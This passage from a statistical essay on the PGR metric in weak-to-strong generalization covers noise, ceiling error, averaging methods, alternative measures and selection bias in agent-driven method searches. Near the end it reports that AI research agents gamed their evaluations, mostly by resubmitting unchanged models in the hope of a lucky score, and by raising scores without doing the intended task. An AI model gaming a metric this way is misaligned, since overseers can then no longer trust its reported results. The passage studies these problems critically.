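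Comparisons are hardest to interpret when both the supervisor and the student change. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements with a 3-billion-parameter supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter student than with a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 3-billion-parameter student. It attributes the difference to the larger student, but the supervisor was also twice as large.

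### Rereading the 2023 trends

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. It was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and rose above 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

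The rise in PGR with supervisor size is stronger evidence of student improvement than it may seem, because PGR would have fallen if a student below its ceiling had stayed the same. For PGR to rise, the students' distance from the ceiling must have shrunk by a larger percentage than the gap between supervisor and ceiling.

The chess result for larger students is less discouraging than the PGR curve suggests, because a larger student usually has a higher ceiling, which lowers PGR even if the student's accuracy stays the same. If a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and its student solves 30%, raising the ceiling from 45% to 60% lowers PGR from 0.40 to 0.25. The accuracy curves for chess did flatten, and Burns and colleagues suspected that some larger students might be getting worse. PGR would fall whether the ceiling rose or the student got worse, so only the accuracy curves can distinguish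 the two.

In reward modelling, a steady PGR of 0.1 means the student's accuracy rises by 0.9 points for each point its supervisor's accuracy rises, if the ceiling stays the same. These students' rising accuracy therefore mostly reflects better supervisors.

The language curves show medians over 22 tasks, and the median PGR can come from a different task than the median accuracies, so readers can't reconstruct one curve from the other. Suppose W, S and C are 50, 60 and 90 on one task, 70, 72 and 80 on a second, and 80, 89 and 90 on a third. The median PGR is 0.25, but the median accuracies are 70, 72 and 90, which would give a PGR of 0.1.

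Burns and colleagues also trained chess models in a chain, with each student supervising a larger one. This improved the final students, whose accuracy kept rising with size instead of flattening. The PGR of a whole chain has to be measured from the first supervisor's accuracy. In a hypothetical chain, the first supervisor scores 20% and the three students have ceilings of 30%, 40% and 60%. If each student closes half the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling, the students score 25%, 32.5% and 46.25%. The PGR is then 0.66 for the whole chain, compared with 0.5 for the last step alone.

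### Correlations that the formula creates

Measurement noise can produce a trend in PGR even when all the supervisors are equally good. W appears in both the numerator and the denominator of PGR, so a supervisor that scores higher on the test by chance gets a lower PGR, provided its student is below the ceiling.

Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, traces this problem to a warning by Karl Pearson in 1897. If two measurements are unrelated but have the same average and spread, the percentage fall from the first to the second has an expected correlation of about 0.71 with the first. Tu applied this to 47 treated sites in patients with gum disease. The correlation between the initial depth of the gum pockets and their percentage improvement was 0.354, so deeper pockets seemed to have improved more. But this was significantly lower than the 0.63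 expected if there were no real relationship, which reversed the conclusion.

Measured supervisor accuracy (W) and PGR can be correlated even when supervisor strength has no effect on PGR. Suppose several supervisors all have a true accuracy of 70%, their students all have 80%, and the ceiling is 90%. If each model is tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions and the ceiling is known exactly, sampling error alone produces an expected correlation of about −0.5 between W and PGR, and about −0.75 between W and the gain.

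Testing both models on the same questions can weaken this effect. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected correlation between W and PGR in this example is close to zero. Experimenters can also split the test questions, using one half to place each supervisor on the horizontal axis and the other to calculate its PGR. Random errors in the two halves then can't create a correlation between a supervisor's position and its PGR.

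Some correlations with the gain from weak-to-strong training come from real differences in accuracy between supervisor and student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports a correlation of −0.85 between this gain and the similarity of the two models. Adjusting for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, so similarity still seems to matter, but much of the original relationship came from the gap.

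An error in the ceiling C changes PGR more when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small, so an error in a shared ceiling can distort the trend in PGR across supervisors. In the next table, the true ceiling is 90% and the true PGR is always 0.5.

| W (%) | S (%) | PGR if C is measured as 88% | True PGR | PGR if C is measured as 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
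| 70 | 80 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 85 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 86 | 88 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A single ceiling run that scores too low by chance makes PGR appear to rise with supervisor strength, and one that scores too high makes it appear to fall. Either curve is smooth, so it can look like strong evidence for a trend, and adding more supervisors wouldn't expose the error.

### Averaging over tasks

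Suppose a student gains 15 points on a task with a 30-point gap and loses 1 point on a task with a 1-point gap. The PGRs are 0.5 and −1, and their mean is −0.25. The pooled ratio, which divides the total gain by the total gap, is 14/31, or 0.45. The mean makes weak supervision look harmful overall, although the student gained far more points than it lost.

Education researchers face the same choice. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) calls the two methods the "average of gains" and the "gain of averages". Hake's official definition uses the second, but many researchers use the first. Franz warns that the mean of several ratios can be biased as well as noisy.

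With more tasks, the median and the trimmed mean are also options. The 25% trimmed mean, or interquartile mean, drops the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the values and averages the rest. In the example below, seven tasks have PGRs of 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8. Their gains total 72 points and their gaps total 145. The eighth task has a gap of 1 point, and its result differs from row to row.

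| Gain on the eighth task | Its PGR | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| +1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

A 5-point change on one task moves the mean by more than 0.6 and the pooled ratio by 0.03. The median and the interquartile mean are the same here only because the PGRs are evenly spaced.

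*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* compared these averages on game scores that, like PGR, are scaled so that one reference point is 0 and another is 1. The mean depended heavily on a few outlying games. The median was noisy and would not change if the scores on nearly half the games were zero. It was also biased when there were few runs. For one algorithm, the expected median with 5 runs differed from that with 100 runs by about 36% of the algorithm's average lead over a competitor. The paper recommends the interquartile mean, which *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still uses, because some easy games have scores high enough to inflate a plain mean.

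The interquartile mean may work less well for PGR, because W and C are new and noisy estimates in each experiment, whereas the Atari reference points, the scores of a random player and an average human, are usually fixed. Trimming can also remove the tasks on which weak supervision did the most damage. The same reinforcement-learning paper found heavy-tailed scores on another set of games, where researchers had divided by a rival algorithm's score. For those games, it recommended changing the denominator to each game's estimated range, as well as changing the average.

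The pooled ratio seems the best single summary when some gaps are small, provided the total gap is well away from zero. It weights each task by its gap, so in the example, two tasks with 30-point gaps would have about 40% of the weight. The ratio therefore measures the share of all the missing accuracy that the student recovered, and does not describe a typical task. A median or interquartile mean describes a typical task better, as long as the individual PGRs are reliable and readers can see them all.

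Averaging over supervisors has the same weakness as averaging over tasks. When a student learns from several supervisors at once, Cui and colleagues average the PGRs calculated against each one. A student with three supervisors scored 0.850 and had a PGR of 0.756, while one with five scored 0.853 and had a PGR of 0.754. The difference is well within the noise, but the student with the higher score had the lower PGR because its supervisors were slightly stronger by this calculation. A supervisor near the ceiling could distort the mean much more. The ceiling was 0.898, so adding a supervisor at 0.88 to the group of three would lower the mean PGR from 0.756 to 0.15 if the student's accuracy stayed the same.

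### Plotting the student against the supervisor

A plot of S against W avoids most of these problems:

1. Make a separate panel for each student model and task, because C depends on both.
2. Put W on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical axis, with the same scale on both.
3. Draw the diagonal line S = W and a horizontal line at C.
4. Add intervals for W and S to each point, and a band around the ceiling that includes variation between training runs.

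Points above the diagonal represent students that beat their supervisors. The fixed student from the start of this section appears as a horizontal row of points that crosses the diagonal at 80%, so it doesn't look like a student that is getting worse. An error in C moves the ceiling line but not the points.

In this plot, all points with the same PGR lie on a straight line with slope 1 − PGR through the corner where W and S both equal C. These lines converge at the corner, which is why near-peer supervisors have noisy PGRs. To check whether PGR is constant, an experimenter can fit a straight line to the points and see whether it passes through the corner. Franz recommends fitting a line with a free intercept whenever it is doubtful that a ratio's numerator is proportional to its denominator.

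A test of the difference in S shows which supervisor produces the better student. It should use the question-by-question differences between the two students on the same questions. A test of the difference in gain instead compares how much each student improves on its supervisor. For the fixed student with supervisors at 70% and 79%, the gains are 10 points and 1 point. The difference between these gains comes entirely from the supervisors, yet it is 3.4 standard errors on 1,000 questions with independent errors.

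Comparing two kinds of supervisor, such as small models and larger ones with shortened training, takes several supervisors of each kind. A standard way to compare groups in medical trials is to model the final score with the starting score as a covariate. *What Is the Numerical Nature of Pain Relief?* recommends this over comparing absolute or percentage changes, and the simulation study *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance* found that it gave more precise estimates. Here, S would be the final score and W the starting score. But trials assign patients to groups at random, so the groups usually start out similar. If one kind of supervisor is more accurate on average, noise in W can leave a false difference between the kinds even after adjustment.

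Comparisons over many tasks should pair the results by task. EleutherAI did this for two training methods and found that the one with a confidence term did better on 16 of 21 datasets. Counting wins alone would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.013. Tests that also used the sizes of the differences gave 0.135 and 0.079, and EleutherAI concluded that the evidence was weak. The same tests can compare two supervisors, using the differences in S. Using differences in PGR instead would give the most weight to the datasets with the smallest gaps.

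## Measures to report beside the ratio or in its place

Several other measures need only a subtraction or a division of W, S and C, the accuracies used to calculate PGR. A few need one more accuracy, such as the student's zero-shot accuracy (Z) or that of a strong model trained on a small number of correct labels (F). The table compares them for one strong model and three supervisors, with Z at 65%, F at 80% and the ceiling at 90%. Each ± is the standard error on 1,000 test questions if the models' errors are independent.

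| Measure | Formula | Near-chance supervisor | Middling supervisor | Near-peer supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy (%) | W | 52 ± 1.6 | 70 ± 1.4 | 88 ± 1.0 |
| Student's accuracy (%) | S | 75 ± 1.4 | 82 ± 1.2 | 89 ± 1.0 |
| Ceiling (%) | C | 90 ± 0.9 | 90 ± 0.9 | 90 ± 0.9 |
| PGR | (S − W)/(C − W) | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.61 |
| Gain (points) | S − W | 23 ± 2.1 | 12 ± 1.9 | 1 ± 1.4 |
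| Shortfall (points) | C − S | 15 ± 1.7 | 8 ± 1.5 | 1 ± 1.4 |
| Share of errors removed | (S − W)/(1 − W) | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.08 ± 0.11 |
| Outperforming ratio | (1 − F)/(1 − S) | 0.80 ± 0.07 | 1.11 ± 0.10 | 1.82 ± 0.20 |
| Supervision gap recovered | (S − Z)/(C − Z) | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Closed fraction | (S − Z)/(1 − Z) | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.69 ± 0.03 |

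PGR is similar for all three supervisors, but which one did best depends on which of the other measures is used. The near-chance supervisor ranks first on the gain and the share of errors removed, because both are measured from W. The near-peer supervisor ranks first on the shortfall, the outperforming ratio, supervision gap recovered and the closed fraction. These four measures have the same reference points in every column, so they rank the students by accuracy.

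### Accuracies, gain and shortfall

The same disagreement occurs in published results. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Llama 2 70B learned to solve GSM8K problems from three supervisors. The paper's figures imply a ceiling of 71.95%.

| Supervisor | W (%) | S (%) | Gain (points) | Shortfall (points) | Errors removed | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.17 | 60.12 | 34.95 | 11.83 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
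| Llama2-7b | 33.81 | 63.76 | 29.95 | 8.19 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.51 | 68.39 | 8.88 | 3.56 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Gemma-2b's student gained the most, Llama2-7b's student has the highest PGR, and Mistral-7b's student is the most accurate. The evidence is strongest for the accuracy ranking. If the errors are independent, Mistral-7b's student leads the other two in accuracy by 2.5 and 4.4 standard errors. The standard error of that student's PGR is about 0.13, more than the whole spread of the last column.

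This supports the paper's decision to report test accuracy in its main experiments. Readers can also use the accuracies to check the arithmetic. The paper's appendix lists a PGR of 75.71% for Gemma-2b's student, but the value calculated from the accuracies is 74.71%, so one digit is probably a misprint. On the harder MATH problems, another student of Gemma-2b has a PGR of −25.81% in the appendix. That student solved 10.0% of 500 problems and its supervisor solved 11.6%, a difference of eight problems.

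The three accuracies don't show how often the models were right on the same questions, so readers can't calculate a paired interval from them.

The gain shows whether the student is better than its supervisor, and by how many points. Its standard error stays at about 1 to 2 points, however small the gap. Large gains are easy with a near-chance supervisor; in the first table, the strong model is 13 points ahead of that supervisor before any training. With the near-peer supervisor, the gain can't exceed 2 points unless the student beats the ceiling, so a gain of 1 point could be half of the available gain.

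The shortfall is the accuracy lost by training on weak labels instead of correct ones. A one-point error in the ceiling changes the shortfall by one point, whatever the size of the gap. But a student that merely copied the near-peer supervisor would have a shortfall of only 2 points, compared with 8 for the middling supervisor's student. A small shortfall therefore has to be reported with the gain to show whether the student outperformed its supervisor.

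Le and colleagues relied mainly on such differences in their reward-model study of May 2026. On one dataset, the supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling was 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points, or one answer in a test of 1,222 pairs. Four training methods gained between 0.82 and 3.36 points on this dataset, which gave PGRs between about 1,000% and 4,200%. Le and colleagues still report PGR to allow comparison with earlier work, but they warn that small gaps can make it extreme.

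The proposed method, which keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model, had a mean shortfall of −0.11 points over 12 combinations of models and datasets, compared with 1.01 points for ordinary training. Its individual results varied widely, from 3.16 points below the ceiling to 2.49 points above it.

Le and colleagues also tested each student on preference datasets that it hadn't trained on, and split the shortfall there into two parts:

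shortfall on new data = (C_new − C_old) + (C_old − S).

C_new, C_old and S are all accuracies on the new dataset. C_new is the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct labels from that dataset, and C_old is the accuracy of one trained on correct labels from the student's own dataset. C_new − C_old is the loss from moving to new data, and C_old − S is the further loss from weak supervision.

In one case, C_new was 72.64%, C_old was 60.98% and a student trained the ordinary way scored 54.42%. Of the student's 18.22-point shortfall from C_new, 11.66 points came from the change of dataset and 6.56 from the weak labels. Averaged over 24 such tests, the change of dataset accounted for 5.22 points of the shortfall. Weak labels added another 1.15 points to it under ordinary training and 0.23 under the proposed method.

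Unlike differences in points, PGRs with different denominators don't add up in this way. In the single case above, the supervisor scored 52.96%, so the student's PGR is 0.18 with C_old as the ceiling and 0.07 with C_new. A PGR measured on new data is ambiguous unless the paper states which ceiling it used.

A method that improves on new data can also get worse at its original task. One method in the study gained 9.95 points on a new dataset but lost 15.67 on its original one. The paper's "net transfer score" subtracts the loss from the gain, which gives −5.72 here.

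### The share of the supervisor's errors removed

The share of errors removed, (S − W)/(1 − W), replaces the measured ceiling with 100%. It is related to PGR by

share of errors removed = PGR × (C − W)/(1 − W).

The last factor is the share of the supervisor's errors that correct labels would have removed. In the first table it is 0.79 for the near-chance supervisor and 0.17 for the near-peer. The near-peer's student therefore can't remove more than about a sixth of its supervisor's errors without beating the ceiling. This keeps the measure stable, but it can make a student that closed the whole gap look like a failure. The measure becomes unstable when the supervisor is almost perfect and is undefined when W is 100%.

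This is the normalized gain used in physics education, with the supervisor's accuracy in place of the class's pretest score. Hake traces the formula to work by Hovland and colleagues in 1949.

Researchers disagree about whether the measure depends on the starting score. *Relationship of Individual Student Normalized Learning Gains in Mechanics with Gender* (Hake, 2002) cites a correlation of only +0.02 between the two over 62 courses. Nissen and colleagues reported a bias, but Coletta and Steinert replied that it came from omitted variables and gave five examples in which it was absent. One such variable, according to *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019), is scientific reasoning ability. Students who reason better may both start higher and learn more.

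Weak-to-strong experimenters can avoid most of this dispute by keeping the student fixed and changing only the supervisor. If a student scores 80% under every supervisor, it removes 60% of the errors of a supervisor at 50% and 5% of the errors of a supervisor at 79%, so the measure depends on the supervisor's accuracy in this case. An omitted variable can still mislead when the students also differ, for example if larger students get better supervisors.

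Nissen and colleagues prefer Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of scores across a class of students. It has no obvious equivalent here, because a single trained model corresponds to one test-taker. Dividing by the standard deviation between seeds would make the same improvement look larger whenever training was more repeatable.

Normalized gain for an individual can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a few high scorers who do slightly worse on the second test can dominate an average. *Normalized change* (Marx and Cummings, 2007) proposes dividing gains by the largest possible gain and losses by the largest possible loss, which keeps the result between −1 and 1.

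Normalized change would make the worst result in Guo and Yang's paper look much less severe. In that result, the ETHICS student scored 66.9% under a supervisor that scored 89.4%. The student made about three times as many errors as its supervisor, so the share of errors removed is −2.1. Normalized change divides the loss of 22.5 points by 89.4 and gives −0.25. From the same starting point, it counts a one-point gain more than eight times as heavily as a one-point loss. That seems a poor property for a measure of whether weak supervision is safe, and −2.1 is the more informative number.

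### Comparing the student with a few correct labels

The outperforming ratio compares weak supervision with training the strong model directly on correct labels, which is an option for anyone who has enough of them to train a weak supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the error of the directly trained model by the error of the student. A ratio above 1 means the student has the lower error. If the ratio is below 1, direct training is more accurate and also avoids labelling data with a second model.

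Dong and colleagues define the ratio for regression, measuring error as the average squared distance from the true values. The nearest equivalent for right-or-wrong questions is (1 − F)/(1 − S), where F is the accuracy of the directly trained model.

In the first table, the near-chance supervisor's student has a PGR of 0.61 but an outperforming ratio of 0.80. The student closed most of the gap, but the experimenter would have done better by training the model directly, without the supervisor. In simulations, Dong and colleagues also found that the student beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model when student and supervisor relied on many of the same features. When they shared few features, the student beat both until there were enough correct labels for direct training to overtake it.

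The number of correct labels has to be reported beside the ratio. When Dong and colleagues trained models to estimate people's ages from photographs, both PGR and the outperforming ratio fell as they added correct labels. In their theory, extra labels reduce the random part of every model's error, so the student can improve while both ratios fall. Adding random noise to the training labels raised both ratios, although in the theory noisier labels increase every model's error.

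The outperforming ratio doesn't include W, so a near-peer supervisor causes no special problem for it, but the ratio also can't show whether the student is worth using. If the supervisor scores 88%, the student 86% and the directly trained model 80%, the ratio is 1.43 even though the supervisor is the best of the three. The ratio also becomes unstable when the student is almost perfect. If a student made 5 errors on 1,000 questions instead of 10, its ratio would double.

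### Different starting and end points

The "supervision gap recovered" metric keeps the measured ceiling but replaces the supervisor's accuracy with the strong model's zero-shot accuracy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* uses this baseline because a strong model can be far more accurate zero-shot than a weak model is after training. The paper introduced the metric for models trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, with a model trained on hard questions as the ceiling. Training on easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap.

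The measure is therefore most useful with near-chance supervisors. A student that learns nothing scores 0, whereas its PGR in the first table would be 13/38, or 0.34. The measure is also stable with a near-peer supervisor, since its denominator doesn't contain W, but it can't show whether the student beat its supervisor. A student at 87% would score 0.88 despite doing worse than the supervisor at 88%.

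The share of the gap recovered depends heavily on the prompt used to score the student before fine-tuning. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, this baseline for Llama 2 on GSM8K was 12.36% with a plain prompt, 18.35% with an instruction to think step by step, and 56.48% with four worked examples written by Gemma-2b, the weakest supervisor. The best student supervised by Gemma-2b recovered 78% of the gap from the 18.35% baseline, but only 24% from the 56.48% baseline. The 24% figure better measures what fine-tuning added, although the worked examples contain some weak supervision.

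The denominator, C − Z, can also be close to zero. The same paper found that a few examples in the prompt brought out most of what Llama 3 70B could do on GSM8K and MATH, and that further training helped little or made performance worse. Supervision gap recovered would be as unstable for such a model as PGR is with a near-peer supervisor.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also start from the untrained model but fix the end point at a perfect score. They had AI agents develop training methods that reduce failures such as deception and flattery, and scored each method on several benchmarks. The "closed fraction" on a benchmark is

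(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Fixing the optimum at 1 removes all the problems caused by a measured ceiling, which are noise in C, a badly trained ceiling model and a negative denominator. The baseline is still measured, though, and the denominator shrinks as the baseline approaches 1. If a model improves from 95% to 97% on 1,000 questions, the closed fraction is 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.14. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks have to be chosen again for more capable models, because the tasks become easier for them.

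Their overall score is the geometric mean of the closed fractions on three to five benchmarks. If any benchmark is at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero. This stops an agent from improving one benchmark at the expense of another, but it creates a new instability near zero. Suppose a method has closed fractions of 0.8 on two benchmarks, and the third has a baseline of 60%. If the method scores 62% on the third, the geometric mean is 0.32, and if it scores 60%, the mean is 0. On 1,000 questions, that difference of 2 points is less than one standard error. Agents could therefore gain from luck, and some resubmitted unchanged methods in the hope of a better score. A zero is also hard to interpret, since the method may have failed on every benchmark or on just one.

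A fixed optimum also hides how much improvement is possible. The best methods closed 96% of the distance for one failure and 26% for another, and the percentages alone don't show whether the second method was worse or its benchmarks were harder to satisfy. In a separate experiment by Chen and colleagues, an AI agent's training closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The released model, which had the company's full alignment training, reached 72% and provides a reference point. Measured against the released model, the agent's method recovered about 90% of the distance. Reporting 65% and 72% side by side gives the same information without a measured ceiling in the denominator.

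### When PGR is still useful

PGR is the best of these measures for comparing tasks of different difficulty. The student that Llama2-7b supervised in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* scored 63.76% on GSM8K and 14.0% on MATH. It gained more over its supervisor on GSM8K (30.0 points against 9.6) but came closer to its ceiling on MATH (3.8 points short against 8.2). Its error rate was 45% lower than its supervisor's on GSM8K and only 10% lower on MATH.

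Weak supervision seems to have worked much worse on MATH by that last measure because even correct labels took the same model to only about 17.8% there, leaving most of the errors. Only PGR shows that the weak labels brought out a similar share of the available improvement on both tasks. It was 0.79 on GSM8K and 0.72 on MATH, with standard errors of roughly 0.04 and 0.15.

PGR also measures the distance from the ideal in a form readers can understand without knowing the task, whereas a shortfall of 3.8 points could be nearly the whole gap on one task and a small part of it on another.

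These advantages depend on a well-trained ceiling and a gap much larger than its noise. When either is missing, the gain and the shortfall are better main results. When both are present, PGR belongs beside them because it measures the fraction of the gap recovered, which neither difference gives alone.

### Reporting checklist

1. Report W, S and C for every task, with the chance level, the number of test questions and the number of seeds for each model.
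2. Give the gain and the shortfall with intervals, calculated from question-level differences if all models answered the same questions.
3. Report the gap divided by its standard error. Print PGR with an interval only if the gap passes a threshold chosen before seeing the student's results, and keep the accuracies for cases that fail.
4. Include the zero-shot baseline and the prompt, especially if the supervisor is near chance.
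5. Describe how the ceiling model was trained, including its number of labels and any extra training that the student also received.
6. If correct labels were available to train the supervisor, report the accuracy of the strong model trained directly on them, and how many there were.
7. For several tasks, state how the average was calculated and show every task's result.
8. For several supervisors, plot S against W.
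9. Publish the question-level answers so that readers can calculate any measure the paper left out.

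## Choosing model pairs and selecting methods by the ratio

When researchers use PGR to pick the best of many training methods, the winner's score tends to be too high, because a method can win by luck as well as merit. The problem grows with the number of methods, and AI agents can now try hundreds in a few days. In their April 2026 study, Wen and colleagues had agents try training methods and select among them by PGR.

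### A search by nine AI agents

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 ran in parallel as agents, working in separate sandboxes but sharing findings and code. Each agent devised a training method, trained a student with it and sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which held the correct answers and returned a PGR.

Wen and colleagues chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student because the performance gap between them was substantial, the supervisor did better than random guessing, and a training run took less than two hours. The first two conditions keep the supervisor away from the student's ceiling and from chance, so the denominator should be stable and the labels should contain some information.

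The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the student judges whether a solution is correct. They allowed new training settings but no other changes. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and that the coding score was about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker for code.

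A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the trial's method the agents' most effective, but the full study identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out too little of Sonnet 4's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way to elicit its preferences.

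Neither account gives W, S or C for any of these results. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization and PGR Metric*, a short summary of the released code, mentions an archive of baseline results but lists no accuracies. The archive may contain W and C, but probably not S for the agents' best student, which was not a baseline. Without these accuracies, readers can't tell how much better that student was, because a rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 is about 7 points of accuracy if the gap between W and C is 10 points, and about 22 if the gap is 30.

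### What one middling pair can show

A high PGR from a middling pair is easier to trust than one from either extreme, but it doesn't show that the method works at other supervisor strengths. For example, the method that Wen and colleagues tried on Sonnet 4 estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines the label with the strong model's own prompted answer. When the labels seem unreliable, it uses the prompted answer instead. With a near-chance supervisor, the student might do little better than the zero-shot baseline and still have a high PGR. With a near-peer supervisor, the prompted answers could be worse than the labels they replace.

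The ranking of methods can also change with the student. *Trust Functions* (2026) compares six ways of training on labels from OLMo2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model that scored 38.5% on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. The table shows three of them. The paper uses the untrained student's accuracy as the baseline for recovery, so the PGRs in brackets are recalculated from the accuracies it reports.

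| Student | C (%) | Gap (points) | Ordinary training (%) | Reward model (%) | Proposed method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 45.8 | 7.3 | 46.5 (1.10) | 41.4 (0.40) | 48.0 (1.30) |
| OLMo2-7B | 62.5 | 24.0 | 61.2 (0.95) | 59.6 (0.88) | 62.7 (1.01) |
| OLMo2-13B | 70.3 | 31.8 | 67.0 (0.90) | 68.7 (0.95) | 68.1 (0.93) |

The reward-model method ranked last of the six with the smallest student and first with the largest, where it led the proposed method by only 0.6 points. Anyone testing only the smallest student would have discarded it. The highest PGR, 1.30, comes from the pair with the narrowest gap, where the student beat the ceiling by 2.2 points.

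### The best of twenty runs

Suppose an agent trains 20 students, each with a true PGR of 0.5, and each measured PGR has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.1. The average of the 20 scores will be close to 0.5, but the highest will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value. An agent that reports only the best run will therefore report a PGR of about 0.69.

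The 1.87 follows from values in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026). The paper also proves a limit on the inflation when the errors are independent but not normal. For 20 runs with a standard error of 0.1, that limit is 0.31.

Only errors that differ between runs can affect which run has the highest PGR. If every student has the same supervisor and ceiling, an error in W or C changes all the PGRs but not their order, so the noise that matters is the noise in S divided by the gap. The next table assumes that the noise in S is 1 percentage point for each run and shows how much the best PGR overstates the true one.

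| Runs to choose from | Inflation in S (points) | Gap of 30 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 1.32 |

Going from 20 runs to 150 increases the inflation by less than 50%, while reducing the gap from 10 points to 2 multiplies it by five. With a 2-point gap, the best of 20 students that recovered none of the gap would appear to have recovered almost all of it.

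Testing every run on the same questions usually reduces the inflation, because an easy set of questions raises all the runs' scores. Viakhirev and colleagues measured this with eight configurations of one language model and 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The best score was 3.1 points too high on average when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and 18.9 points too high when each answered its own 8. Much of that difference comes from the larger number of questions per configuration.

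In the April study, the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the best model, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.

Such repeated selection can build up a large error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and kept a new version only if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, it was still 1 to 5 points higher, which would add 0.05 to 0.25 to PGR if the gap between the supervisor and the student's ceiling were 20 points.

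Overfitting to a validation set is often milder than this in ordinary machine-learning research. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the difference between validation and true performance stays small. That difference is small on the original measure of performance, but it can be large in PGR. One point of excess accuracy would hardly matter in most studies, yet it adds 0.2 to PGR when the gap is 5 points.

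Selection on noise probably can't explain most of the agents' lead in the April study. If 150 equally good methods all had a true PGR of 0.23, the best would score 0.97 on average only if each score had a standard error of about 0.28. With a 20-point gap, that would mean a standard error of 5.6 points in the student's accuracy, far more than a test of reasonable size should have. The 0.94 on mathematics also suggests a real improvement, since the agents had developed the method on chat data. Noise is a bigger problem when deciding whether the true PGR is 0.97 or 0.85, or when ranking methods with similar PGRs, such as 0.78 and 0.75.

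The comparison with the human researchers is also uneven because the agents had many more attempts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that reporting a system's best score on the data used to select it inflated the score by 1.5 points after 3 attempts and 4.0 points after 50. Of two equally good systems, the one with more attempts would therefore appear better.

### Submitting the same model again

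An agent can exploit noise without training anything new if the scorer itself is noisy. In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, a language model graded some of the answers, so the same trained model could get different scores. (A fixed set of right-or-wrong predictions always has the same PGR, so the agents in the April study needed new seeds to get new scores.)

A monitoring system and a follow-up review found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods in the August study. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that repeating it was rational. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 as a winner.

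Removing deliberate repeats doesn't remove the bias, because choosing among honest attempts also favours lucky ones. Chen and colleagues note that the agent scores they compared with human researchers' scores were the best of roughly 150, and so biased upwards.

Agents in the April study also found ways to raise their scores without doing the intended task, and a few in the August study tried to. Preventing this requires secure evaluations and human inspection of the methods; a larger test set wouldn't help.

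### Safeguards and their costs

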